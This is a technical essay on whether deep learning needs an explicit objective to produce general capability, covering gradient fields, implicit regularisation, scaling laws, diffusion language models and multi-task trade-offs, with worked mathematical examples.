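# Does deep learning need an explicit objective to produce intelligence?

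## What does it mean for a learning system to minimise an objective?

Deep learning builds computer systems whose behaviour comes from data or trial and error rather than hand-written rules. The systems are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes a result to the next layer. Textbooks usually describe training as minimising a single number, the loss, which measures how badly the network does on its data. *Deep Learning for AI*, the Turing Award lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, similarly describes a network as acquiring its connection strengths by following the gradient of a function that measures its performance.

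It is less clear that general ability depends on such a number. Some successful methods combine several losses or run them in sequence. Others use updates that do not follow the slope of any function, and in some searches nobody sets a target. How much these cases prove depends on what "having an objective" means, and people use the phrase in at least three ways.

### How training works

The parameters of a network are the numbers that training changes, chiefly the weights. Large language models have billions of them. Write the whole list as θ, the network's output for an input x as f(x), and the output that the designers want as y. A penalty ℓ compares the two, and the loss is the average penalty over the training data:

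L(θ) = average of ℓ(f(x), y)

For a network that sorts photographs, ℓ might be small when the network gives the right label a high probability and large when it gives that label a low one.

The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. A positive slope means that raising the parameter would raise the loss, so training lowers that parameter a little; a negative slope calls for the opposite. Gradient descent makes all these changes at once,

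θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

and then repeats the calculation from the new position. The number η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the slopes efficiently by working backwards from the output layer. Averaging over all the data at every step would cost too much, so stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Each estimate is noisy, but it is right on average.

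Methods differ in where y comes from. In supervised learning people provide it, for instance by labelling photographs. In self-supervised learning it comes from the data. Designers hide part of an image, or the next word of a text, and train the network to fill it in. Bengio and colleagues favour training on prediction first because sound, images and video carry far more information than labels or rewards. A label drawn from N categories carries at most log₂(N) bits, or about ten bits for a thousand categories, and a reward carries only a few.

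Reinforcement learning has no target outputs. The network encodes a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. After every action the environment returns a number, the reward, and the sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. Designers often give later rewards less weight, which is called discounting. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, write the resulting objective as the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Training is meant to raise this quantity, which is the same as minimising its negative. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, treats the choice of such a policy as a case of the principle of maximum expected utility. An important difference from supervised learning is that the data change along with the parameters, because a changed policy meets different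 situations.

The loss is only one of the things that designers decide. Richards and colleagues argued in 2019 that designers specify three components of an artificial network: the objective function, the learning rule (how the parameters change) and the architecture (how the units connect). They thought neuroscientists should study brains in the same terms. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a paper on modelling altered states of consciousness, lists the training data as a fourth component. It also cites a large comparison in which networks with different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations about equally well. The comparison measured resemblance to brains, not ability, but it is a reason not to infer a network's objective from how the trained network behaves.

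The framework is useful here because it distinguishes the objective from the learning rule. A designer can choose a loss and then update the parameters with a rule that does not follow the loss's gradient.

### Three claims in one word

When people say that a network minimises an objective, they may be talking about its designers, its updates, or the course of its training.

The claim about the designers is that they chose a written objective in advance, a formula whose value training is meant to lower or raise. Anyone with access to the training code can check this.

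The claim about the updates is stronger. At every setting of the parameters, a training rule moves them in some average direction, and the update field assigns that direction to each setting. By convention, the field is written as g and training moves along −g, so ordinary gradient descent on a loss L has g = ∇L. Training is gradient descent exactly when g is the gradient of some function, called a potential function for the field, whether or not anybody wrote that function down.

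A symmetry test can rule out a potential function. If g is a gradient, its i-th entry is the derivative of some function with respect to parameter i. The effect of parameter j on update i is then a second derivative of that function, and for smooth functions the order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the effect of j on i must equal the effect of i on j. Nota and Thomas cite this as the Clairaut–Schwarz theorem and use it in reverse to show that a smooth field with even one mismatch at one point is not the gradient of any function near that point. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (Ziyin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) assumes this symmetry throughout its theory of training, which covers any update field that has it.

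The weakest of the three claims, about the course of training, is that some quantity falls along every path the process can take. Mathematicians call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. One example is the total energy of a marble rolling in a bowl. Friction steadily reduces this energy, even though the marble overshoots the bottom, climbs the far side and seldom takes the steepest way down.

A potential function that training descends in small enough steps is also a Lyapunov function, but a Lyapunov function need not be a potential function. A written objective guarantees neither. For example, a method that uses stop-gradient has a written loss, but its update treats a target that the network itself produced as a fixed number. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver and colleagues, 2025) proves that such updates are in general not the gradient of any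 smooth function.

### An example with two parameters

Take a model with just two parameters, x and y, and the update field

g = (2x + y, x + 2y).

Raising y by one unit adds 1 to the update for x. Raising x by one unit adds 1 to the update for y. The field passes the symmetry test, and its potential function is x² + xy + y², as one can confirm by taking the slopes. Now flip one sign:

g = (2x + y, −x + 2y).

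The effect of y on the first update is still 1, but the effect of x on the second is −1. No function has these slopes. If one did, its rises and falls along one anticlockwise trip round the circle x² + y² = 1 would add up to −2π. The function would then be about 6.3 lower at the end of the trip than at the start, which is impossible because the start and end are the same point.

Training with the flipped sign nevertheless goes well. Along −g, the rate of change of x² + y² is

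2x(−2x − y) + 2y(x − 2y) = −4(x² + y²).

The cross terms cancel, and the result is negative everywhere except at the origin, so the squared distance from the origin falls steadily as the parameters spiral in towards (0, 0). Two steps from (1, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1 lead to (0.8, 0.1) and then (0.63, 0.16), reducing x² + y² from 1 to 0.65 and then to about 0.42. The squared distance is therefore a Lyapunov function for the process, even though the process does not descend the gradient of any function.

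Splitting the spiral field into (2x, 2y) and (y, −x) shows why. The first part is the gradient of x² + y², and it pulls the parameters towards the origin. The second is a pure rotation, which *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) uses as its smallest example of a field with no potential. On its own, and in infinitely small steps, the rotation would carry the parameters round the origin for ever at a constant distance, so it neither speeds up nor slows down the inward movement. *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* (2025) applies a similar split to learning rules in general, writing an update as a gradient plus a remainder, and notes that any asymmetry must come from the remainder.

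A falling loss curve is almost no evidence about whether the updates are a gradient. In this example, the function x² + xy + y², the potential of the symmetric field, also falls at every moment under the spiral field. Its rate of change there is −(3x² + 4xy + 5y²), which is never positive. An engineer who plotted only that function would see a downward curve in both cases.

A field can fail the symmetry test merely because its parameters have different learning rates. Doubling the learning rate for x in the symmetric field gives (4x + 2y, x + 2y), which fails because the cross-effects are 2 and 1. The loss still falls, and measuring x in different units restores the symmetry, though no fixed change of units can do this for the spiral. Such rescaling is common in training. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent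 gradients. Ziyin and colleagues include Adam in their theory only where its effective update field passes the test, perhaps with the optimiser's memory counted as extra parameters. On the strictest reading, then, much ordinary training on a single written loss is not quite gradient descent on that loss either. The cases that should count against the standard picture are those where the updates rotate, as they do in the spiral.

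A learning rule can converge even if its updates don't follow the gradient of any objective. Nota and Thomas give the example of temporal-difference learning, a standard rule for predicting future reward. Its expected update is not in general a gradient field, yet the rule converges to a known solution with a linear predictor and suitable step sizes. With nonlinear predictors, such as neural networks, that guarantee no longer holds and it can diverge. *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) shows that a wide class of rules that lower a loss count as gradient descent if one may redefine the distance between parameter settings, so it is important to specify the distance.

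### Lowering a loss and reaching its minimum

Training a system to minimise a loss does not guarantee that it will reach the lowest point. If training moved continuously down the gradient, the loss would never rise, but as Ziyin and colleagues remark, training need not end at a minimum, local or global. Real training moves in discrete steps, which can raise the loss. In the symmetric example, with a learning rate of 1, a single step from (1, 1) lands on (−2, −2) and raises the loss from 3 to 12.

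With smaller jumps the effect is subtler. Ziyin and colleagues show, building on earlier work in numerical analysis, that gradient descent with learning rate η behaves approximately like continuous descent on a slightly different function,

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²,

where the added term is the squared length of the gradient. The steps therefore favour regions where the slopes are gentle, a preference that nobody wrote into the loss. In one test they trained a small two-layer transformer (the architecture behind current language models) to reverse sequences of 16 tokens, and after up to a thousand steps they raised or lowered the learning rate fivefold. The higher rate led to smaller fluctuations in the updates, as their theory predicts. In a simple linear model it led to larger ones. The formula is an approximation for small η, and in their own measurements the quantities that should agree drift apart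 as the learning rate grows. Still, it means that the function a network descends can differ from the one in the code even in the plainest kind of training.

Older studies of networks of the size used for image tasks found little sign that the weights settle at a point. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, followed networks through training and found that the weights were still making large movements through flat regions when the loss levelled off. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) examined runs in which the loss fell over the long term but rose at many individual steps. One explanation it offers is that the loss curves too sharply around nearby resting points for training to settle into them at the step size used. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, observe that weights often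 oscillate indefinitely instead of converging, and give evidence that networks whose training is nonetheless statistically stable do better on new data.

Doing well on new data is a different goal from reaching a low training loss. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the open textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates this with two curves, one for the loss on the training examples and one for the expected loss on all the data the model might be given. The curves have their lowest points in different places, so a model that perfectly minimised the training loss would not have the lowest expected loss, which is what its designers want. Arguments about what a network would be like at the exact minimum of its training loss describe a system that nobody has trained and that, on this account, would be undesirable.

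### One objective or several

Designers often want more than one thing from a network. The simplest approach is scalarisation, which combines several losses into one weighted sum. A network that must both recognise objects and estimate their distance might minimise L₁ + 0.5·L₂. This is a single function with a single gradient, so it passes the symmetry test. However, a person still had to decide how much weight to give each loss, here by choosing 0.5.

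Other arrangements are harder to describe as minimising a single objective. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) observed that machine learning had begun to use cost functions that vary across layers and over time, and hypothesised that brains do something similar, with different costs in different regions and at different ages. When one loss replaces another halfway through training, each stage may be ordinary gradient descent, but the whole run does not minimise any single fixed function.

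Different losses can also act on different parameters at the same time. In the small game that Letcher and colleagues analyse, one player controls x and tries to lower xy, while the other controls y and tries to lower −xy. Each player follows the gradient of its own loss. Together, these gradients form the rotational field (y, −x), so the pair circles without end. The two losses sum to zero everywhere, so their sum has no slope to follow. The number of losses is therefore a poor guide to whether training minimises a single function. It matters more which loss moves which parameters, and when.

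### Judging general capability

General capability means competence across many tasks for which nobody trained the system separately. A calculator multiplies well but has no general capability. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a price index for AI services, explains why a single benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is not enough to measure general capability. No benchmark has scores for every model, benchmarks saturate and drop out of use, and each has defects. The paper therefore estimates one capability number per model from all the available scores.

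The research organisation Epoch AI maintains a current public measure built on the same principle, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes its method. The statistics resemble those used for school exams in which pupils sit different papers of unequal difficulty. A fitting procedure assigns an ability to every model and a difficulty to every benchmark, choosing the values that best explain all the scores together. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models and tests that link them. The fit uses no information about dates or computing power, yet the estimated abilities rise roughly in a straight line over time, which is some reassurance that they measure something real.

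*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capability, lists the benchmarks in the index, which cover coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and agentic work (tasks in which a system acts over many steps). The scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a gap of twenty points means only a difference as large as the one between those two models.

As a test of general capability, Epoch's index covers breadth better than it covers the condition about separate training. Developers deliberately train models on code and mathematics, and one would need the training history to know how much of a high score came from that practice. Analysts also compute the index after the fact. Developers may look at benchmark scores when they decide what to build next, but no network is trained by gradient descent on its index score. So if general capability comes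 from minimising an objective, that objective is something other than the index.

This leaves room for several disagreements that are easy to confuse. One is whether an objective is necessary for general capability. A single capable system that arose without an objective would settle this, provided that everyone agrees on what was missing. A capable network with a written loss but no potential function shows that capability does not require gradient descent on a function, but leaves open whether it requires a written target. Another is whether an objective is sufficient. Testing this requires designers to keep to one written loss and see whether general capability follows, and even if it does, the architecture and the data may be partly responsible. A third is whether "it minimises X" describes present systems well, since one loss could suffice in principle even though the systems people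 use are trained in many stages with different losses. The phrase can also refer either to the process that adjusts the parameters or to the finished network, and a network produced by minimisation need not itself act to minimise anything.

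## Is next-word prediction enough on its own to produce general ability?

Pretraining language models is the largest test of whether one written loss is enough to produce general capability. In this long first stage, a network learns from a broad collection of text, and the loss measures only how well it predicts the next piece of text. Models with no other training can answer exam questions, solve word problems and pick sensible endings for stories once a prompt shows them the format. The products people use also go through later stages with other losses. It is harder to say how much of the pretrained models' ability comes from the objective.

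### The loss, token by token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training loss is the cross-entropy,

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the T tokens of the text. Only the probability of the token that actually came next enters the sum. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A probability of 0.5 costs −log 0.5 = 0.69 nats, 0.9 costs 0.11 and 0.01 costs 4.61. A text of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9 therefore has a loss of 0.40.

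Accurate probabilities give the lowest loss. Suppose that after a certain phrase the next word is "rain" in 70% of cases and "snow" in the rest. A model that gives "rain" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 nats on that word. An overconfident probability of 0.9 raises the loss to 0.76, and a probability of 0.5 raises it to 0.69. The 0.61 is the entropy of the choice, the lowest average loss any predictor can reach. Nobody knows exactly how large this entropy is for real text.

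Much of the early fall in the loss comes from learning common words, spelling and grammar, which account for many tokens but require little intelligence. The rest of the reducible loss comes from tokens that depend on something harder. The total on an invoice depends on addition, the next line of a computer program depends on what the earlier lines do, and a French sentence printed under its English original depends on translation. No designer has to list these tasks, because the text contains them and one formula scores them all. A network can predict some tokens from memory, such as those in a famous quotation, but one that can add will predict the total on a new invoice better than one that has only memorized old totals.

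This argument shows that skills would lower the loss. Only experiments can determine whether training produces a network that has them and whether a given collection of text contains enough examples of each.

### What the loss predicts

The best-known experiments concern scaling laws, which relate the loss to the size of the network and the amount of text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form as

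L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results. The loss falls towards the floor E as both N and D grow.

Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that the loss of language models falls predictably as they are scaled up over many orders of magnitude. They concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, so several large models in the following years were trained on too little text for their size. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to choices such as how to count parameters and how long to warm up the learning rate. Lourie and colleagues add that small models are very sensitive to their training settings. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings per model size, they found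 no scaling law. With 256, they found an accurate one, starting from models of just 4 million parameters. Scaling laws therefore describe well-tuned training, and a poorly tuned run can have a much higher loss than they predict.

The curves are also shallow. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) fitted one to ordinary next-token models in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. On their curve, ten times as much computation lowers the loss from about 2.74 to about 2.38 nats per token.

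A drop in loss of a third of a nat would matter little if abilities did not come with it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and argued that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted performance against loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same collection of text, architecture and tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) for all of them. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese, from general knowledge to mathematical word problems.

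Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss had the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they had processed. On eight of the twelve test sets, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and word problems, all models scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The threshold stayed the same when the researchers measured the probability that the models gave to the correct choice, which can rise gradually. They ran this test because some critics had attributed such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly correct answers.

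These scores come from pretrained models that were given at most a few worked examples in the prompt, so they are direct evidence that a single loss can produce some general capability. The 2.2 figure, however, is specific to one collection of text and one tokeniser. A tokeniser that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model fewer but harder predictions, which raises the loss per token even if the model is no worse.

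Research on compression avoids this problem by measuring bits per character. A standard coding method can store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) writes bits per character as the loss per token multiplied by a factor for the tokeniser, so the compression score is the training loss in other units. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared bits per character with benchmark scores across published models and found correlations of −0.88, −0.95 and −0.89 on three tests of common sense and knowledge. It calls the relation a universal principle, but correlations among existing models cannot establish that. Models that compress text well also tend to be larger and to have processed more text, and either could explain their higher scores.

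Experiments that change one ingredient at a time give better evidence. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) did this with more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are snapshots of networks during training. It plotted each checkpoint's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the model's size, the optimiser settings or the length of text the model could take in hardly moved the curve. Even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture, moved it only slightly, but changing the training text moved it a lot. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern across different ways of stretching a limited supply of text. Runs of all kinds and sizes fell on a single curve when plotted against their loss on held-out text.

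Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity–capability correspondence (perplexity is the exponential of the loss). They also cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of individual tasks improve reliably with scale. The two results are compatible because two networks with equal loss may score equally on a task even if the curve linking loss to score has an unexpected kink or dip.

### How little one skill weighs

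The loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens, and any one skill helps predict very few of them. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it raises the probability of the correct token from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on those tokens falls by log 9, or about 2.2 nats, but the average loss falls by only about 0.0002 nats.

Such a change is too small to see on a normal training curve. Wang and colleagues consider their scaling laws a good fit because every measured point is within 0.5% of them. At a loss of 2.38, 0.5% is 0.012 nats, enough to hide the presence or absence of more than fifty such skills. The tenfold increase in computation that lowers the loss by about 0.36 nats would correspond to about 1,650 skills if nothing else lowered the loss.

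The loss is an average over all tokens, which suggests why it predicts broad ability well but specific skills poorly. A large fall in the loss has to come from improvement in many places at once, and a broad benchmark measures much of that improvement. Two networks whose losses differ by a thousandth of a nat may still differ in several skills that users care about, and either one may be better at a given skill. Averaging also explains why the choice of text matters so much. If a designer doubles the number of tokens that depend on arithmetic, the formula for the loss stays the same, but arithmetic counts twice as much in it. A complete description of the objective therefore has to specify the training text.

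### Equal losses, unequal networks

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) examined whether two networks with the same loss on the same text could still differ in ability. It used artificial languages, for which the researchers could calculate the lowest possible loss. The networks learned to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides, using the same cross-entropy loss. To measure ability, the researchers usually froze the trained network and fitted a simple linear classifier to its internal activity. In one language, the classifier had to identify the grammatical categories at given places in a sentence.

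One study compared an ordinary network to one trained with an extra objective meant to make it worse at later tasks without raising its loss. The comparison also included a hypothetical network, the look-up table, whose internal activity consists of the exact probability of every word.

| Network | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
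| Training meant to spoil it | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The difference between 3.204 and 3.206 is 0.002 nats, which leaves room for about nine skills of the size imagined above. But lower loss doesn't explain the better performance, because the look-up table has the lowest loss of all and the worst results. Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy on the later tasks kept rising after the loss had stopped falling, and that larger networks did better than smaller ones at nearly the same loss.

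Two networks can predict equally well but differ in how useful they are for a later task. Suppose every sentence in a language has as many opening as closing brackets, and a network is trained to fill in one hidden bracket. One network could count the visible brackets of each kind and fill in the kind with fewer. Another could combine many random features that together give the right answer for every valid sentence. Both would have a loss of zero. If the later task is to count the surplus of opening brackets in arbitrary strings, most of which are unbalanced, the first network already computes the counts it needs, while the second network's features are of little use.

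Two networks that give the same probabilities for every possible context would behave identically when prompted. The difference found in these experiments appears when someone trains a network further or gives it text unlike its training text. Both are routine for present-day language models, so the difference matters in practice. The finding is limited, though, because the networks tested had come very close to the lowest possible loss on simple data, and real language models are nowhere near that point.

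Two papers from 2026 report similar mismatches in real language models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* compares models that differ only in weight decay, a rule that shrinks all weights a little at each step. Lower pretraining loss usually went with better final performance. But in several groups of models, some with similar losses performed differently, and in other groups the model with the lower loss did worse. The amount of weight decay that gave the lowest pretraining loss did not always give the best final model. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, a standard architecture reached a slightly lower training loss than the paper's own design, Keel, but Keel did better on the later tasks.

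These cases seem to contradict Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that architecture and optimiser settings hardly mattered. I think the size of the differences explains most of the apparent conflict.

Their curves cover such a wide range of losses, from early to late training, that a gap of a few thousandths of a nat would be too small to see. They also measured the loss on correct answers without training the models further. Even so, some published models lay clearly off the curve, perhaps because their first and last layers share weights.

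### Prediction without a next word

A model can also learn from text without reading it from left to right. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a model of 8 billion parameters, LLaDA, to fill in blanks. For each training text they drew a masking rate t between 0 and 1 and hid each token with probability t. The network then predicted all the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides, with the loss

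L(θ) = −E[(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens)],

where the sum runs over the hidden tokens and E is the average over texts and maskings. The factor 1/t makes up for the few predictions that a low masking rate leaves. To write, the model starts from a row of blanks, fills them all in, blanks out the tokens with the lowest probabilities and repeats.

After pretraining on 2.3 trillion tokens, LLaDA answered 65.9% of the questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 65.4% for LLaMA3 8B, an ordinary next-token model of the same size. It did worse on a set of reasoning tasks (49.8% against 57.6%) and on hard science questions (47.9% against 53.1%). This comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss, since LLaMA3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens of different text. Nie and colleagues provide better evidence by also training next-token models on their own data. These models had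 similar overall results on six tasks for the same amount of computation.

Nie and colleagues conclude that the abilities come from fitting the distribution of text, and that next-token prediction is only one way of doing so. The loss they use to train LLaDA is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, which next-token training minimises directly. Wang and colleagues point out that this bound equals the average next-token loss when the tokens come in a random order. LLaDA is therefore good evidence that models don't need to predict tokens in reading order, but not that they can do without a single written objective, because LLaDA was trained on one too.

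The choice of loss does affect how much computation training takes. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models to measure how much more computation a diffusion model (the family to which LLaDA belongs) needs to match the loss of a next-token model. It needed 17.8 times as much when the loss was measured by the bound, but 12.8 times when the same networks were scored in the order in which they actually fill in blanks, so a good part of the reported gap came from how the loss was measured. Models that go through the text in blocks from left to right, and fill in blanks only within a block, needed as little as 7.8 times as much with blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 times with blocks of 4. With blocks of one token, these models would be next-token models, so some of that saving comes from moving closer to next-token prediction.

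Other forms of noise work too. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared several types of noise in models of up to 570 million parameters and found that they reached similar losses when computation was the limiting factor. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) have since scaled discrete diffusion models up to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0*.

### What gradient descent adds to the loss

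If many networks have nearly the same loss, something besides the loss determines which of them training produces. One influence is the learning rate h, through the modified loss already mentioned, L + (h/4)‖∇L‖². *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) derives this formula with a method from numerical analysis.

Write g for the gradient of L at the current position θ. One step of gradient descent lands on θ − hg. A smooth descent that lasts for a time h ends somewhere slightly different, because the slope changes along the way. The method looks for another smooth process that does end where the step lands. Give this process the velocity −g + hf, where f is an unknown correction. Its acceleration is approximately Hg, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. After a time h it has reached

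θ − hg + h²f + (h²/2)Hg,

apart from terms of order h³. This agrees with the gradient step if f = −½Hg. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2Hg, so the corrected velocity, −g − (h/2)Hg, is exactly the downhill direction of L + (h/4)‖∇L‖².

A single parameter is enough to check the result. With L = θ²/2, a starting point of θ = 1 and h = 0.1, the gradient step gives θ = 0.9. Smooth descent ends at about 0.9048 on L and about 0.9003 on the modified loss.

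The extra term is zero wherever the slope is zero, so when each update uses the full data, the term affects the path of training more than it favours one exact minimum over another. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) finds that with small batches, each update carries a term for the slope of its own batch. Individual batches still have slopes at a point where the average slope is zero, and in language they always will, because no network can predict text perfectly. Liu and colleagues prove that once stochastic gradient descent has reached the lowest loss, the remaining noise makes it drift along the set of equally good networks towards flatter places, where small changes to the weights raise the loss least. In one of their comparisons, the loss was less than half as sharply curved around the ordinary network as around the spoiled one, and the ordinary network was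 5.5 percentage points more accurate. However, the theorem is about plain stochastic gradient descent with very small steps, and they trained their transformers with a variant of Adam.

*On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends the step-size analysis to Adam. All such derivations require smooth losses and small steps, as *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) notes of the original result. Training in practice often meets neither condition.

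*Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference* (Chaudhari and Soatto, 2017) reaches a stronger conclusion about noise. It proves that, although the noise averages out, a long run of stochastic gradient descent settles around low values of a function other than the loss, with an added term that favours spread-out solutions. This happens because the noise is very uneven, and in deep networks it may act in as few as 1% of directions. The most likely paths then go round in loops instead of jittering about a resting point, like the rotating updates in the spiral example, even though the designers wrote down one loss and computed its gradient correctly.

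The choice of optimiser makes a measurable difference in practice. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent with a noiseless method that uses curvature to choose its steps. The two methods found different kinds of solution, and the loss barriers between solutions were lower for stochastic gradient descent than for the other method.

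### Networks found by guessing

Still, networks may not need gradient descent's bias toward certain solutions to do well on new data. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) removed that bias altogether. They drew every weight of a small image network at random, and redrew them all until the network classified every training image correctly. On new images, the networks found this way did about as well as those trained with stochastic gradient descent.

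The task was very small. In a talk on the work, Chiang and colleagues describe networks with more than 10,000 parameters that had to distinguish two classes of images after 2 to 32 training examples. Such a network could fit all its training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, so success was not guaranteed. Their explanation is that good solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights than bad ones, so a randomly drawn solution is likely to be good. But they compared only networks with similar training losses. Without that matching, gradient descent would have done much better, because guessing mostly finds solutions with higher losses.

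Theory gives partial support. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that, in the setting it analyses, guessing gets worse as networks become wider and better as they become deeper. Chiang and colleagues had seen guessing improve with width in their experiments, so the small cases may not be a safe guide. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) consider a network of width W and depth D drawn at random from all those that fit n training examples. They prove that if a smaller network, of width w and depth d, can explain the data, the large one's error rate on new data is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a small network of width 10 and depth 3 inside a large one of width 1,000 and depth 10, wdWD is 300,000, although the large network has about nine million weights. The bound holds because a large network can imitate a small one in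 an enormous number of ways, and these imitations outnumber the networks that fit the data by accident. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that nobody could run this procedure at a useful size, and their proof assumes that a simple explanation of the data exists.

Guessing networks without using gradients still requires an objective, because someone has to check each network against the data. These results therefore weaken the claim that general ability depends on gradient descent, but they don't show whether it depends on an explicit objective.

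Randomly guessing a language model's weights is hopeless from scratch, but Gan and Isola (2026) found in *Neural Thickets* that random changes to the weights work surprisingly well after pretraining. They added small random changes to pretrained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In larger models, a larger share of the changes improved performance on a given task. Most of the improved models got better at one task and worse at others. When Gan and Isola tried thousands of random changes and chose each answer by a vote among the 50 best models, the result mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning for the same training computation, though some of the gain came from better formatting of answers.

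They also ran a small experiment that bears on why the text has to be varied. They trained a simple network to predict the next value of a curve, then looked for small random changes to the network that would make it continue a straight line well. Without pretraining, no small change helped. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect at them, and random changes hardly altered its behaviour. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, small random changes produced a wide range of predictors, including good ones for straight lines. Both pretrained networks used the same next-value prediction loss, and only the data differed.

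## What does training on many tasks at once show?

Multi-task learning trains one network on several tasks, each of which may have its own loss. A network trained with many losses is an obvious candidate for a capable system without a single objective. Researchers can also vary the number and kind of tasks to see whether broader ability follows, as Gan and Isola did on a small scale with their curves.

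### Turning many losses into one

When tasks compete for a network's capacity, usually no setting of the parameters is best for all of them. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) defines the standard terms for these compromises. One setting dominates another if its loss is no higher on any task and lower on at least one. A setting that no other setting dominates is Pareto optimal, and the losses of all such settings make up the Pareto front. Moving along the front improves one task at the expense of another.

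Scalarisation picks a point on the front by minimising

w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_K L_K,

where the weights are positive and add up to one. The exact minimum of this sum is always Pareto optimal, because any setting that dominated it would have a lower weighted sum. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) notes that the results depend heavily on the hand-picked weights and that even experts find them hard to choose. Part of the decision about what the network should be good at therefore stays outside the objective.

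Minimizing a weighted sum of task losses can't select some compromises, whatever the weights. For example, three models might have losses of (1, 5), (5, 1) and (3.5, 3.5) on two tasks, so that each model beats each of the others on one task. If the first task has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the two lopsided models have weighted sums of 5 − 4w and 1 + 4w. These average 3, so at least one is always lower than the balanced model's 3.5. Minimizing the sum therefore never selects the balanced model, even if the designer prefers it.

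Xin and colleagues point out that weighted sums can reach every optimal trade-off when each loss is convex (shaped like a bowl), but the losses of neural networks are not. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) worked out when weighted sums miss some trade-offs in two-layer linear networks. If the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can do its best on all of them at once, and any weights will find that optimum. If the layer is narrower, the achievable results form several curved surfaces, and the balanced compromises tend to lie where these surfaces cross, which no weighted sum can reach. The proofs for narrower layers cover only those with a single unit or with one unit fewer than the number of tasks. Hu and colleagues add that the result for wider layers also holds for non-linear networks that are wide enough,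 so weighted sums should cause the least trouble in large models.

### A conflict between two tasks

Suppose a network has two parameters, and the gradients of its two losses at the current setting are

g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1).

With a small learning rate η, the step −ηd lowers each loss by about η times the dot product of its gradient with d. If d is the plain sum of the gradients, (0, 1), the step lowers the second loss by about η and leaves the first unchanged to first order.

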